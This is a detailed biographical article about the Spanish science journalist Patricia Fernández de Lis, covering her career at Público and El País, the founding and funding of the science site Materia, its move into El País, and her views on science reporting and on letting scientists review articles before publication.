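# The career of Patricia Fernández de Lis, Spanish science journalist

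## How did she come to run the science section of Público?

Patricia Fernández de Lis (born in Madrid in 1972) is a Spanish science and technology journalist. She is best known for Materia, a science news site she started with several colleagues in 2012, which became the science section of the newspaper El País in 2014. She was still its chief editor in June 2022, when she gave an interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *Science Media Days in Madrid* (2022).

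Before Materia, Fernández de Lis spent more than ten years as a reporter at El País, the general newspaper with the largest circulation in Spain. She also ran the science section of Público, a left-leaning national daily, from its launch in September 2007. Her title there was *redactora jefa*, which English-language biographies tend to translate as "editor in chief" or "chief editor", making it sound as if she ran the whole newspaper. A redactora jefa runs one section and answers to the paper's editor, called the *director* in Spanish.

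Most of what is known about her early years comes from a short biography in the news pages of *El Escéptico*, the magazine of ARP-SAPC. This Spanish association, which promotes critical thinking and campaigns against pseudoscience, gave her a prize in 2011. According to ARP-SAPC's *Primer contacto*, she has a degree in journalism from the Complutense University of Madrid and a master's in journalism from the school that the Autonomous University of Madrid runs jointly with El País. The biography gives no year for either and mentions no training in science. In 2013 she told Mètode, a popular science magazine in Valencia, that she did not much care whether science journalists were scientists as long as they were good journalists.

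### Technology as a business story

She probably got into El País through her master's, since the paper's newsroom has long recruited from the school. If she had worked there for more than ten years when she left for Público in 2007, she must have started by about 1997, at 24 or 25.

She covered new technology and the internet for Negocios, the paper's business supplement, for the economics section and for the Sunday magazine, El País Semanal. Those years included the dot-com boom and crash, and most newsrooms then treated technology as a story about companies and money, which would explain why she worked mainly on the business side. She also worked for a time on Sociedad, the section where Spanish papers without a science desk usually put their science and health stories. Of her jobs at El País, this one is the most likely to have brought her into contact with scientific research, but there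 is no record of how long she stayed or what she wrote there.

A second biography comes from the Instituto de Astrofísica de Canarias (IAC), the astronomy institute of the Canary Islands, which invited her to speak at a meeting on La Palma in October 2015. It lists interviews with Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google, along with several cover stories for the Sunday magazine. Speaker biographies like this one pick out the famous names and skip the routine work. The IAC did not date the interviews either, but Schmidt only joined Google in 2001, so if he spoke as head of the company, that interview took place in the second half of her time at the paper.

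In 2002 she received what the IAC called the German Marshall scholarship for young European leaders. The German Marshall Fund is an American foundation that works on relations between the United States and Europe. Its fellowships are not science awards, but go to people in politics, business and the press whom it expects to rise. She was then covering the technology industry and had good prospects in economic journalism, and nothing about the fellowship suggested she would leave that field.

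She was already teaching information technology journalism, too. For three years she gave classes on a specialised course at the school where she had taken her master's.

She said in 2021 that she had at first hoped to cover international news or do big, grandiose assignments, but that life had taken her towards science and technology instead. She had no regrets about it. She also said that a degree is fine but people learn the trade by working, and that a journalist can get a great deal out of assignments that do not at first seem like her kind of work. She was looking back over some 25 years, and people tend to make their careers sound tidier when they recount them, but her account fits the rest of the record, which shows no early vocation for science and no single moment when she chose it.

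### A daily science section

Fernández de Lis joined Público's founding team as head of the science section, according to the IAC. ARP-SAPC described her, less exactly, as a founder of the newspaper. Neither biography explains who chose her, or why they wanted a technology reporter for the job. The section's remit suggests a partial explanation. "Ciencias" covered technology, health and the environment as well as research, so she already knew about a quarter of its subject matter.

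According to the IAC, she had a staff of seven. Both the IAC and ARP-SAPC say the section filled three to four pages a day, but she told Mètode in 2013 that it was four to six.

The lower figure is safer. ARP-SAPC was writing while the section was still being published, whereas she was speaking more than a year after the last issue and making the point that the section had been very large. Two biographies agree, but they are so similar (both also rank the section among the largest in the European press) that they probably draw on the same text, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Neither compares the section with that of any other European paper, so the ranking is best taken as the section's own description of itself.

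Even at three pages a day, seven people had to produce more than a thousand pages a year, in competition with the day's other news. The big Spanish papers had taken up science in the 1980s mainly through supplements. La Vanguardia of Barcelona ran its first four pages in October 1982 and published science and medicine supplements in various formats until 1997, and El País started one called Futuro in 1989. A supplement gives science dedicated space but also separates it from the news, whereas Público included science in its regular daily pages.

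The section had a column called "La ciencia es la única noticia" ("Science is the only news"). Fernández de Lis (2021) explained in *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios*, a speech accepting an award for Materia, that the phrase comes from Stewart Brand, the American writer who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*. As she retold his argument, a newspaper's human-interest stories are the same old gossip, and its politics and economics are the same dramas and empty words. On this view, human nature hardly changes, but scientific innovations accumulate until they transform the world, so only science is news in the sense of being new.

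This argument goes too far, and she conceded that science might not be the only news. Her narrower claim was that the space the Spanish media gave to science in 2007 bore no relation to its effect on people's lives, and that citizens without good information about it would be at the mercy of advances they could not understand and had no say in directing. She named Manuel Lozano Leyva, a nuclear physicist, and Carlo Frabetti, a mathematician and writer, among the column's contributors. Both were in the audience for the speech. She also said that the people who later founded Materia had first come together at Público.

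### Did readers want it?

Fernández de Lis told Mètode that the science section "always managed to put two science articles among the ten most visited" on Público's website. Her favourite example is 11 July 2010, the day Spain won the football World Cup. She said football filled the most-read list of every news site in the country, but an article about a European Space Agency mission ranked seventh at Público. She did not name the mission, but the most likely candidate is Rosetta, a probe on its way to a comet, which had flown past the asteroid Lutetia the day before.

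These are her recollections, from an interview in which she argued that editors are wrong to think the public has no interest in science, and there are no published traffic figures to check them against. The story about the final is specific enough to be believable, but "always" may be an exaggeration by someone who loved the job.

She gave more detail about readers' tastes in a chapter for the Fundación Dr. Antonio Esteve's *El científico ante los medios de comunicación* (2013), a collection of essays for scientists who deal with the press. In her experience, anthropology and astrophysics were more popular online than nearly everything else, and so, to her surprise, were hard subjects such as particle physics and mathematics. She based this on more than seven years of editing science news on the internet. Seven years before 2013 is 2006, when Público did not yet exist, so she was either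 counting some of her technology work at El País or rounding up.

A most-read list is also limited evidence of public interest in science, because it records only what people click on among the things a paper offers, and a paper with three or four pages of science a day will attract readers who like science. In the same chapter, she warned that science pages on the internet may reach only people who are already interested. As evidence of wider interest, she cited the national survey by the Spanish Foundation for Science and Technology, in which the share of people who mentioned science unprompted as an interest rose from 9% in 2008 to 13% in 2012, almost exactly the years when Público was in print. Her section seems to have had a loyal public that was larger than most editors supposed, though this evidence does not show whether it was large enough to help keep a newspaper alive.

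### Two prizes and the end of the print edition

The section's first big recognition was the special Prisma prize for 2010, which the jury gave to Público as a newspaper. The Casa de las Ciencias, a science museum in A Coruña, awards the Prisma prizes for science communication, and the IAC called them the most prestigious of their kind in Spain. The jury praised the science section as an attempt to give science a leading place in a daily paper, which it considered very notable in the Spanish press of the time.

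The second prize went to her by name. On 2 April 2011, at their annual assembly in Madrid, the members of ARP-SAPC voted unanimously to give her the Mario Bohoslavsky prize, which is for non-members who have advanced science, critical thinking or scientific education. She collected it on 22 October at one of the association's evenings of talks in a Madrid pub. The association cited the attention that Público paid to science and critical thinking. By 2015, the IAC's biography described the prize as recognition of her own contribution to the fight against pseudoscience. The two descriptions are similar, since she decided what the section ran, but the original citation was for the newspaper's coverage, and she received the prize as the person in charge of it.

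By then she was also teaching science journalism on a master's course at the Carlos III University of Madrid. She had been a technology reporter ten years earlier, and it had taken her about four years to become one of Spain's better-known science editors.

Público stopped printing in February 2012, during a recession that put some 4,000 Spanish journalists out of work within a year, according to a count by the national federation of press associations that Fernández de Lis cited in her 2013 chapter. The website carried on, but Público had laid off Fernández de Lis and the colleagues who, according to the introduction to the IAC's *The Severo Ochoa award has given an impulse to excellence in science*, went on to create Materia.

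## How was Materia founded, and how did it reach El País?

*Spanish Science Site Materia Builds Audience via Creative Commons* (Maite Fernandez, 2013) reports that nearly 126 people at Público lost their jobs when the print edition ended. Readers soon began writing to the science reporters among them, by mail and through social networks, Patricia Fernández de Lis told Mètode. Some were friends and relatives, but many were strangers who did not want science to disappear from the news. After thinking about the messages, she said, the team decided that they could and should carry on by themselves.

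Five years later, she gave Méndez (2018) a slightly different reason in *Nuevos modelos de periodismo científico*. She said the section had done very well, winning prizes, producing some of the paper's most visited stories and filling six pages a day, the top of the range she had given in 2013. The two reasons are compatible, but neither was much of a business case. People who write to journalists who have just lost their jobs are the ones who miss them most, so their letters are weak evidence of how many others would read a new site, or pay for it.

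The team also believed that no other outlet would give science as much space as Público had, although El Mundo still had a daily science section and SINC, a public news agency, covered only research. No Spanish newspaper was likely to hire a whole desk of science reporters at once during a recession, so if the team wanted to stay together, they probably had to start their own outlet.

On publishing online, Fernández de Lis told Mètode that the internet was already "the present of science communication", and that there were plenty of blogs but perhaps not enough science news in Spanish. In the 2012 national science survey, which she cited in her chapter for the Fundación Dr. Antonio Esteve, 40.9% of respondents named the internet first when asked where they got their information about science, compared with 31% for television and 7.6% for paid daily newspapers. Cost must also have been a factor,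 since a group of unemployed journalists could hardly have afforded to print a newspaper.

### The basement in Calle Noviciado

Materia began in the basement of a building owned by an Evangelical church on Calle Noviciado, in central Madrid. In her 2021 speech, Fernández de Lis said the team shared the space with a refugee aid centre, where people from all over the world came looking for a new start. Their neighbours told them that an asylum seeker had about a 2% chance of approval. She said the journalists' situation was nowhere near as hard, but their odds of success may have been similar.

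A lawyer who helped set up the company saw that the founders worked with a lot of trust and almost no protocol, and predicted that they would be fighting within months. A well-known journalist, whom Fernández de Lis did not name, told them that projects of this kind were destined to fail. She conceded that the data may have supported both predictions.

Designers whom Fernández de Lis called world-class helped the founders with the website and logo, scientists lent their reputations, and fellow journalists helped them work out what Materia should be. Other people became patrons, giving money to what she called a crazy idea and expecting nothing back. She gave this account nine years later, at an award ceremony attended by many of those friends, and may have played up the early doubts about the project, as successful founders often do. But the money worries were real. She told Méndez that the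 paperwork and the search for funding had been the hardest part, and that the daily journalism had been the easiest because they already knew how to do it.

Materia went live on 3 July 2012, less than five months after Público stopped printing. A post published that day on escepticos.es, a Spanish sceptics' website, announced a new outlet for science, health, the environment and technology, directed by Fernández de Lis and staffed by former members of Público's "excellent" science section. She gave the same date in her 2013 chapter. The IAC's 2015 biography, *Patricia Fernández de Lis*, gives 3 June, probably a slip between *junio* and *julio*.

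Fernández de Lis treats the founders as a group in her accounts, and she did not list them in her speech. The newsroom had seven people in early 2013, the same number as the Público desk, while Méndez wrote in 2018 of a group of six. Daniel Mediavilla, one of the site's writers, had a front-page story on 13 August 2014 about whether experiments on mice give misleading results for human disease (Materia, 2014).

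### What the site published

Materia was a news site whose founders insisted on having a newsroom. They published a sort of manifesto, quoted by Maite Fernandez, which said the site would not be a container for freelancers' stories with no editorial structure behind them, or a catalogue of gadgets and product launches. Fernández de Lis told her that the team believed in sharing a physical room, where they constantly discussed what to select and how to edit it.

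Materia's early stories included one on neurologists in Nazi Germany who used the brains of the regime's victims for research, and another on the weaknesses of supposedly secure internet connections. Besides news, it published interviews, opinion, videos and interactive features.

Materia sometimes checked what other outlets had printed. In March 2013 it reported on a man who said he had found a cure for migraine but offered no proof. In her chapter, Fernández de Lis complained that 20 Minutos, a large free newspaper, and the website of the public broadcaster RTVE had given him attention. Materia had been set up to replace this sort of story, and 20 Minutos was one of the papers that republished its articles.

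Fernández de Lis estimated that the team had almost a hundred years of combined experience, an average of about 14 years each, and thought it was probably the most specialised newsroom in the Spanish-language media. She was judging her own staff as their director, but few Spanish outlets in 2013 had seven full-time science journalists.

The site also had an editorial council of scientists and scholars from Spain and Latin America. Three of them had won a Prince of Asturias award, Spain's best-known international prize: the palaeoanthropologist José María Bermúdez de Castro, the malaria researcher Pedro Alonso and the Argentine philosopher Mario Bunge. It is hard to tell how much the council did. Fernández de Lis wrote that experts helped to improve the articles every day through comments on the site and on social networks, but people outside the council could comment too. She also wrote that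 in its first months Materia corrected at least ten articles with readers' help, noting each change at the foot of the article and crediting the person who had prompted it.

### Giving the articles away

Unusually, any other outlet could reprint Materia's articles in full without paying. The site used a version of a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that authors attach to their work in advance, and Materia's version required only that the outlet credit the source. The Communication Initiative's *Materia, La Web de Noticias de Ciencia*, a short listing based on the site in September 2012, described it as an experiment in producing news for republication in Spain, Latin America and the United States, so free republication was part of the plan almost from the start.

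Fernández de Lis had a civic and a commercial argument for letting other outlets republish Materia's articles. She believed that investment in science sets prosperous societies apart, that spreading knowledge is part of that investment, and that the information should therefore reach as many people as possible. If newspapers had stopped producing science news, Materia would take it to their readers. Republication brought in no money directly, she told Maite Fernandez, but every outlet that linked back to Materia made the site better known and raised its ranking on Google.

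By early 2013 about 200 outlets had taken up the offer and republished the site's work. In Spain they included the national dailies ABC and La Razón, and the television channel Antena 3 gave Materia a section on its website. In Latin America they included La Nación in Argentina, El Comercio in Peru and El Observador in Uruguay. NPR, the American public radio network, used some articles on its Spanish-language site, and the Russian agency RIA Novosti translated others. Fernández de Lis seemed just as pleased that El Pirineo Aragonés, a small local paper, printed a report on Sabiñánigo, a town in the Pyrenees that she described as one of the most polluted places in the world. Teachers also used the material, through the regional government of Andalusia and a network run by the Organization of Ibero-American States.

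Under the licence, when people read Materia articles on the website of 20 Minutos, any advertising income went to that paper instead of Materia.

### How many people read it?

All the audience figures come from Materia or from people writing on its behalf, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Almost 200,000 unique users a month at the end of 2012, and more than 1.1 million page views | Fernández de Lis's 2013 chapter |
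| 185,000 unique users a month and more than 1.5 million page views in total, February 2013 | Maite Fernandez |
| 1.5 million users "in only one year" | IAC biography, 2015 |
| About 25 million unique users a month, including the sites that republished its articles | Fernández de Lis's 2013 chapter |

The first two rows agree well and are the most reliable. They suggest the site had a little under 200,000 readers a month, about 30% of them in Latin America. If both page-view figures are running totals since the launch, the site added some 400,000 views in the six weeks or so before mid-February, or between one and two pages per visitor each month. Most visitors probably followed a link to one article and left after reading it.

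The IAC biography's figure of 1.5 million users could be right, since a site with 200,000 visitors a month, many of them new, might reach that many people in a year. But 1.5 million is also the number of page views reported in February 2013, and whoever wrote the biography may have confused the two.

The 25 million figure only makes sense as the combined audience of every site that carried Materia's work, including people who never opened a science story. Materia's own readers would make up less than 1% of it. Fernández de Lis used the figure in her chapter to support the statement that Materia had the largest audience of any science news site in Spanish. That may well have been true, but the combined audience of other sites is not evidence for it.

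She also claimed hundreds of thousands of followers across Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and Storify, which looks too high for 2013. Materia had about 43,000 Twitter followers that February, and even in August 2014 it had only 87,700, plus some 59,500 likes on Facebook. Still, doubling its Twitter following in 18 months was good growth for a site with seven staff.

### Paying for it

Patrons got Materia started, but it needed a regular income. It took advertising, but not for horoscopes, fad diets, polluting companies or anything the team found offensive. In early 2013 it was also planning to hold conferences, make special editions for tablets and phones, and ask readers for donations. Fernández de Lis told Maite Fernandez that readers had to realise that good journalism costs money and they would have to pay for it in some way. In August 2014 Materia was asking for donations through a button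 marked "¡DONA!" at the top of its front page, beside the one for republishing articles.

There are no published accounts, but Materia's advertising income can be roughly estimated. At ten euros per thousand page views, a generous rate for a news site, 1.5 million views would have earned 15,000 euros in seven months, or about 300 euros a month for each member of staff. Advertising on Materia's own pages could not have funded the newsroom, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

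Fernández de Lis also continued to teach at the Carlos III University, where in 2015 she was a lecturer on the master's degree in communication of science, technology and the environment. In December 2012 the Knight Foundation, an American foundation that supports journalism, gave her what the IAC's biography calls a scholarship. The original word was probably *beca*, which can also mean a grant or a fellowship. The biography does not give the amount or the purpose, so it is unclear whether any of the money helped Materia. Also in 2012, when she was already running a company, she was one of 20 Spaniards from the business world chosen to meet the president of Ford.

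### The offer from El País

Fernández de Lis told Méndez that the proposal came from El País and that other media had also made offers. She said that Materia was sustainable by then, if precariously, and that she did not know whether it would have survived on its own. Her account is believable, partly because it does not flatter her.

El País had made its own staff cuts during the recession, and it already had science writers. Materia offered a team that had worked together since Público and a name that readers of science news knew. El País could give the team salaries and a far larger audience. In her 2021 speech, Fernández de Lis also thanked the paper for the trust and freedom it had given them from the beginning.

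The terms of Materia's deal with El País are known only in outline. The IAC's biography says that Materia "became associated with" El País in September 2014, and that the newspaper appointed Fernández de Lis to run its science and technology coverage. The IAC's interview with her mentions an agreement and two editorial teams joining. Neither source gives a price or says whether El País bought the company or only hired its staff and took over the name. In an advertisement for a series of science books, El País (2016) called Materia "the newspaper's science website", which suggests that within two years it regarded the site as its own.

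The new section started in October 2014, a little over two years after the launch. It kept the name Materia, and Fernández de Lis returned to the newspaper she had left in 2007.

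## What has she done at El País since 2014?

El País made Fernández de Lis *redactora jefa* of science and technology in September 2014. She had held the same rank at Público, but El País was a much bigger newspaper. The IAC described her by the same title in 2015, and she was still running Materia in June 2022, the latest date with firm evidence of her post.

Her first task was to combine the Materia team with the science writers already at El País. In 2015 she told the IAC that this had been "a fantastic experience". She said El País had reporters and popularisers with great reputations, and Materia brought its own large readership. As a section head less than a year into the merger, she was unlikely to criticise it in an interview, and she did not explain how the two groups divided the work.

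According to the IAC, by October 2015 she was also on the board of the Spanish Association for the Communication of Science, which brings together science journalists and people who do outreach. She advised ONGAWA, a Spanish development charity with roots in engineering, and had given talks in the United States, Mexico and Estonia.

### The section in 2015

Under the El País name, Materia published daily news on physics, biology, astrophysics, neuroscience, health and the environment, along with videos, photo galleries, opinion and interactive pieces. Fernández de Lis told the IAC that its regular features included "Ciencia en español" ("Science in Spanish"), which explained the work of Spanish and Latin American researchers and suited the site's many readers in Latin America. Another, "El Juego de la Ciencia" ("The Game of Science"), offered games and logic puzzles.

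The IAC coordinated the third feature, "Crónicas de Astromanía", which ran stories and anecdotes about space. This was an odd arrangement because the institute was helping to produce a section that also had to report on its research. Anecdotes about space are unlikely to do much harm, but the feature slightly blurred the line between the work of scientists and the work of journalists. Soon afterwards, Fernández de Lis told a meeting organised by the same institute on La Palma that people should distinguish between the two.

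### How the desk chose its stories

In a 2021 interview, she described how the desk had worked before the pandemic. Its week depended heavily on the scientific journals, which send studies to reporters early under embargo, on the condition that they publish nothing before a set time. The studies arrived between Tuesday and Thursday, and the whole team went through them, discussed which ones deserved a story, and divided the work. They did this in the El País newsroom, talking all day about the news, much as they had in the basement in Calle Noviciado.

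They aimed for about two news stories a day and spent a lot of their time deciding whether a subject was worth covering. Fernández de Lis said they preferred quality to quantity. Two stories a day is about 700 a year, probably fewer than the same people had written at Público, where they had to fill at least three pages every day.

At ten each morning the section had to post its main topics on the newspaper's intranet for the editors to see. Sometimes Materia suggested which stories should go in print and which online, and sometimes an editor asked for a particular story for the front page. By 2021, she said, print hardly mattered any more. Online, the team used traffic to decide when to give a story more prominence, and tried to hold articles back for quiet days, when they would not compete with a political row.

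She relied so much on journals because they are dependable. An important discovery will almost certainly appear in one, and publication is already a sign that the subject matters. The drawback is that every other science desk receives the same studies at the same time. Pampa García, then chief editor of the news agency SINC, said in 2021 that embargoes had led many outlets into reactive journalism, in which they depend on their sources and do not look for original stories. Fernández de Lis partly agreed, saying her desk had been very tied to the journals' agenda, although it also looked for its own stories and did interviews.

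She said the section's usual readers were mostly older men, and she wanted more women and young people among them. She thought this would also require a more varied team of reporters. She was the only woman among Materia's seven founders.

### *Heroes of Spanish science*

Fernández de Lis also did some reporting while she ran the section. In July 2018 she wrote *Héroes de la ciencia española*, a long article for El País Semanal about researchers who were doing good work in Spain with too little money, too few staff and insecure contracts. It appeared a few weeks after the new Socialist government set up the first ministry since 2011 devoted to science and innovation, under Pedro Duque, an astronaut who had flown in space twice.

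Public research bodies had faced limits on permanent hiring since 2012, so many managers kept people on successive temporary contracts. According to the article, the courts ordered these bodies to reinstate or compensate 242 workers between 2013 and 2017. That total includes only people who sued and won, so the number on such contracts was probably much larger.

She made a similar comparison of equipment. A high-end cryo-electron microscope, which shows the detailed structure of molecules in cells, cost about four million euros. Germany had around 40 of them and the United Kingdom 20 or 30, but Spain had none. Óscar Llorca, who used the technique at the national cancer research centre in Madrid, had nevertheless won a share of the funding from an international grant programme that chose 21 of nearly 900 projects. He told her that Spanish scientists often made up for missing resources with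 "ingenuity and time".

Her other sources included Pilar Martín of the national cardiovascular research centre, Roderic Guigó of the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, the former science minister Cristina Garmendia and Duque himself. Martín complained that bureaucracy was suffocating researchers. Guigó wanted the minister to copy newer centres that Spain had created outside the universities and the Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas (CSIC), the country's largest public research organisation. He said these centres rewarded merit and gave young people more opportunities. Peter Klatt, an Austrian-born researcher, was hopeful but thought nothing would change without new laws and more money, "with or without Pedro Duque".

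Duque said there had been too many heroics in Spanish science, and the article's title seems to come from that remark. He was negotiating with the finance ministry to end the advance checks on research centres' spending, and was sure the next budget would include more money for science.

These are the opinions of people who worked in research or were responsible for it, and nearly all of them stood to gain from a bigger science budget. The figures for contracts and microscopes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's mood. Fernández de Lis also gave her own view in 2018, writing that the researchers' demands had gone unheard until a few weeks before and that the new minister could turn the situation around. She was less reluctant to judge national science policy than she had been three years earlier, when she told the IAC that doing so was not a journalist's job, although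 she added in the same answer that no country could build a stable research system if its funding rose and fell with the economy.

### The pandemic

Covid-19 made science the main news, and Materia's reporters already knew how to read a virology paper. They explained how the different vaccines worked, how the immune system fights the virus and what mutations in the virus meant. They also followed the attempts to develop a Spanish vaccine. Materia was one of the first outlets to interview Katalin Karikó, the biochemist whose RNA research made some of the vaccines possible.

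Its greatest success was an October 2020 article about how the coronavirus spreads through the air in a living room, a bar and a classroom. The reporters worked closely with the paper's graphic artists on it. CSIC (2021) reported that it had reached more than 12 million readers, become the most read piece in the history of El País, and been translated into many languages, including Chinese. In 2022 Fernández de Lis also told the European Science-Media Hub that it was the paper's most read piece, and cited this as proof that people who know no science will read about a difficult subject.

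The figure almost certainly came from El País, and "readers" probably means visits or devices, which would count some people more than once. The record can only cover the years since the paper began measuring its web traffic, because nobody knows how many people read a given article in print. Even so, 12 million is about 60 times Materia's monthly visitors at the end of 2012.

But it is weaker evidence of an interest in science. In the autumn of 2020 infections were rising again in Spain, and people had to decide every day whether to meet their families or go to a bar. They needed the information, and the graphics made it easy to use. Fernández de Lis seems to have understood the difference, since in 2021 she called the way readers had consumed science news during the pandemic out of the ordinary.

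Much of the desk's work in those months never reached the public. In her November 2021 speech, Fernández de Lis said the team liked to joke that it had spent more time discarding false or unchecked information than publishing news. The joke is plausible, because scientists were posting studies online before other experts had reviewed them, and rumours about cures and vaccines circulated constantly.

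She apparently meant discarding information by keeping it out of El País, rather than by chasing it across the internet. In June 2022 she told the European Science-Media Hub that it was not journalism's job to quieten the noise on social media. She said that trying to do so would leave reporters no time for their own work, and that she was not sure it would have any effect.

### The prize from the CSIC and the BBVA Foundation

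On 15 June 2021 the CSIC and the Fundación BBVA, the foundation of one of Spain's biggest banks, announced the winners of their new prizes for science communication. The two prizes, one for journalists and one for researchers, were worth 40,000 euros each and drew 114 nominations in total. Materia won the journalism prize, and five scientists who had explained the pandemic on television and in the press shared the prize for researchers.

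The prize was for the founding team, and the Fundación BBVA's *Premios y Ayudas CSIC* (2021) lists seven members: Fernández de Lis, Manuel Ansede, Miguel Ángel Criado, Francisco Doménech, Nuño Domínguez, Daniel Mediavilla and Javier Salas. Méndez, who counted six, either left somebody out or did not include the director.

The jury called the team the world's leading example of science communication in Spanish and considered Materia comparable to the science sections of major international media. It also praised the site for critical journalism that went beyond announcing discoveries and showed both the strengths and the limitations of science. Fernández de Lis used very similar words in the same CSIC press release, saying that Materia did not just recount one discovery after another and showed the shadows of science as well as its lights. Either she was echoing the jury or the jury had taken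 the description from Materia's nomination, in which case it shows how the team saw itself.

The prize was awkward because Materia was accepting money from the CSIC, an organisation it has to cover critically. But there is no sign that it won the prize through gentle coverage. Her 2018 article described how the courts had caught public research bodies, a group that includes the CSIC, misusing temporary contracts. It also included Guigó's advice to look outside the CSIC for a better model.

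Rosa Menéndez, then president of the CSIC, singled out Materia's work among the Spanish media in her speech at the ceremony on 11 November 2021 and named Fernández de Lis as the team's captain (Menéndez, 2021, *Discurso en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios y Ayudas CSIC*). When the prize was announced, Fernández de Lis had shared the credit with El País for investing in science news and said she hoped other newspapers, radio stations and television channels would do the same.

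### Technology and artificial intelligence

The descriptions of her job from 2021 and 2022 mention only science. She may have handed over technology by then, or the people introducing her may have left it out because they were interested in Materia. There is no firm evidence of her title in 2025 or 2026.

The gap matters most for artificial intelligence, which became a major news story after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Her interviews and speeches from 2015 to 2022 do not cover it, and any articles she has signed about it since then would be in El País's own archive. *Intereses editoriales en el debate sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (González-Arias and López-García, 2024) lists El País among ten Spanish dailies that based articles on a *New York Times* report about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Nothing connects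 Fernández de Lis with El País's article.

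## How does she think science should be reported?

Fernández de Lis set out her views on science reporting in a book chapter, a speech and several interviews between 2013 and 2022. In 2013 she was running a small free website that depended on the goodwill of scientists. By 2021 she was running a section at a large newspaper that sold subscriptions. She kept most of her principles, but she became warier of scientists and came to a very different view of how to pay for science reporting.

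### Who should do the work

She told Mètode in 2013 that a science journalist, like any other journalist, needs curiosity and common sense. She said curiosity matters because science rests on creativity and wonder, and common sense helps reporters tell real progress from pseudoscience, bad research, press releases and disguised advertising. She considered a science education a bonus. In 2022 she gave the European Science-Media Hub almost the same list, and added that reporters must ask the right people the right questions.

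Her chapter for the Fundación Dr. Antonio Esteve has an example of what she meant by common sense. The news agency Europa Press had reported that the yeti might be real, a cross between a hominid and *Homo sapiens*. She thought the yeti was almost the least striking part of the story, since *Homo sapiens* is itself a hominid.

Common sense helps people doubt a claim to have cured migraine, but it is less help with a modest result from a badly designed trial, which sounds plausible. Tal Yarkoni, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point in Undark's *Scientists and Journalists Square Off Over Covering Science and 'Getting it Right'* (2018), saying that people often think they understand the big picture well enough to avoid serious errors, when the problems are in the details.

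She seems to think that science reporters need years of work on the subject, but not necessarily a degree. Few desks in Spain offered that experience. In the 2013 chapter she complained that big newsrooms thought specialists too expensive and gave science stories to newly arrived interns, who had neither the training nor the sources to understand them. In a 2021 interview she said that some outlets had hurriedly trained science reporters to cover the pandemic.

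She also said in 2022 that reporters should not treat everything in print as "the word of God", even in peer-reviewed journals, where other experts check a study before it appears. A year earlier she had called the journals a reliable guide to what mattered. The two statements are compatible, because an important paper can still be wrong. In 2013 she had already written that even the editors of *Science* and *Nature* exaggerated their press releases to get attention.

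Other journalists share this caution. In the interviews for *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research*, some described peer review as slow, imperfect and open to bias. One was sceptical of older research if there was no follow-up and no newer study had reached similar conclusions.

### Scientists as sources

In many kinds of journalism, sources would rather keep their information to themselves, but Fernández de Lis said in the 2021 interview that scientists may want coverage, and that this carries "a certain danger". She did not explain the danger, but a source who gains from a story has a reason to exaggerate the result, and a grateful reporter may not check it closely. Universities also supply ready-made material in press releases. According to *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, these have become the main link between academic research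 and the media, and their content is very likely to end up in the news.

As a safeguard, she asks several researchers about the same study, including some who did not write it. She described this as necessary in 2013 and as her desk's usual practice in 2021.

Her complaint about scientists changed. In the 2013 chapter she regretted that few of them understood a journalist's working day and that few were willing to explain their results to the public, though she found their fear of careless reporters understandable. She thought publicly funded researchers had a certain moral duty to tell taxpayers what the money had produced. She also hoped Materia would be part of the Spanish and Latin American scientific community.

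By 2021 scientists were willing to talk to journalists, but some wanted to control how the story was written. She said these scientists saw journalists as mere translators of their papers and needed to understand that journalists work with them, not for them.

The later position is sounder, because an outlet that belongs to the scientific community will find it harder to report on that community's failings. It was also easier to hold at El País, which was one of the biggest newspapers in the country and which a researcher looking for publicity could hardly ignore. Materia, in 2013, had needed scientists' names and free advice.

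### Should scientists read the article first?

Her firmest rule is that scientists don't see an article before publication. In 2021 she said that some believe they own the information journalists produce, and that her team never sends it to them to check. She was more relaxed in 2013, when she told Mètode that scientists asked to check articles and to have readers' comments deleted. She attributed these requests to their discomfort at losing control of their research online, and thought younger researchers, who had their own blogs, were already getting used to it.

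Many scientists think they should see the text. Undark, an American science magazine, reported on a Twitter poll by the neuroscientist Kyle Jasmin, in which 79% of more than 4,600 respondents favoured review before publication. Most of those in favour were scientists. People choose whether to answer a Twitter poll, so the percentage is weak evidence of what scientists in general think.

Their arguments are better than the poll. Matthew Huber, an earth scientist at Purdue University, said that journalists introduce errors when they paraphrase him, and that two people can easily misunderstand each other even in good conditions. He wanted to review the text but did not ask for final say over it. Some journalists agree. Philip Ball, a veteran science writer, was happy to show sources their quotes or the text if it helped him get the science right.

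Erin Biba, a freelance science journalist, called this "an easy way out" for reporters who should check their own facts. Others said that no White House reporter would let a politician review a quote. The comparison is not quite fair, because a politician usually objects to how a quote looks, while a scientist may have spotted a real mistake. But scientists care about appearances too. One journalist commented on the Undark article that a source, after seeing part of a quote, had asked for a whole paragraph from an old press release to be added to the story.

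*¿Tienen razón los investigadores al quejarse de la información periodística sobre ciencias?* (Meneses-Fernández and Martín-Gutiérrez, 2015) provides some Spanish evidence on what scientists do with a draft. It examined 42 features by journalism students at the University of La Laguna in the Canary Islands. The students interviewed researchers and technical staff, wrote the features and emailed them to the interviewees for correction.

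The interviewees made 538 corrections, or about 13 per feature. A piece on electron microscopy received 45, and only three features received none. Most of the changes were to wording and style, which are the journalist's responsibility. In 13 features, the interviewees added material promoting themselves or their work.

Other results favour the scientists. In 14 features the interviewees did not recognise some of their own statements, although some admitted they had not explained themselves well. The two researchers also judged that only five features met their standard of correspondence with reality, which requires reporters to stick to the facts and check their data. But the reporters were third-year students, and Materia's reporters would presumably have done better.

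The study compared the drafts with the corrected versions but did not look at the published articles, so it does not show whether readers got more accurate journalism. Earlier studies have a related problem. Carsten and Illman (2002) noted in *Perceptions of accuracy in science writing* that many of the sources' comments in those studies pointed to objective errors, but a sizable number were about style or missing detail. Experts and writers often disagree about what accuracy is, which makes it hard to say how much it improves with review.

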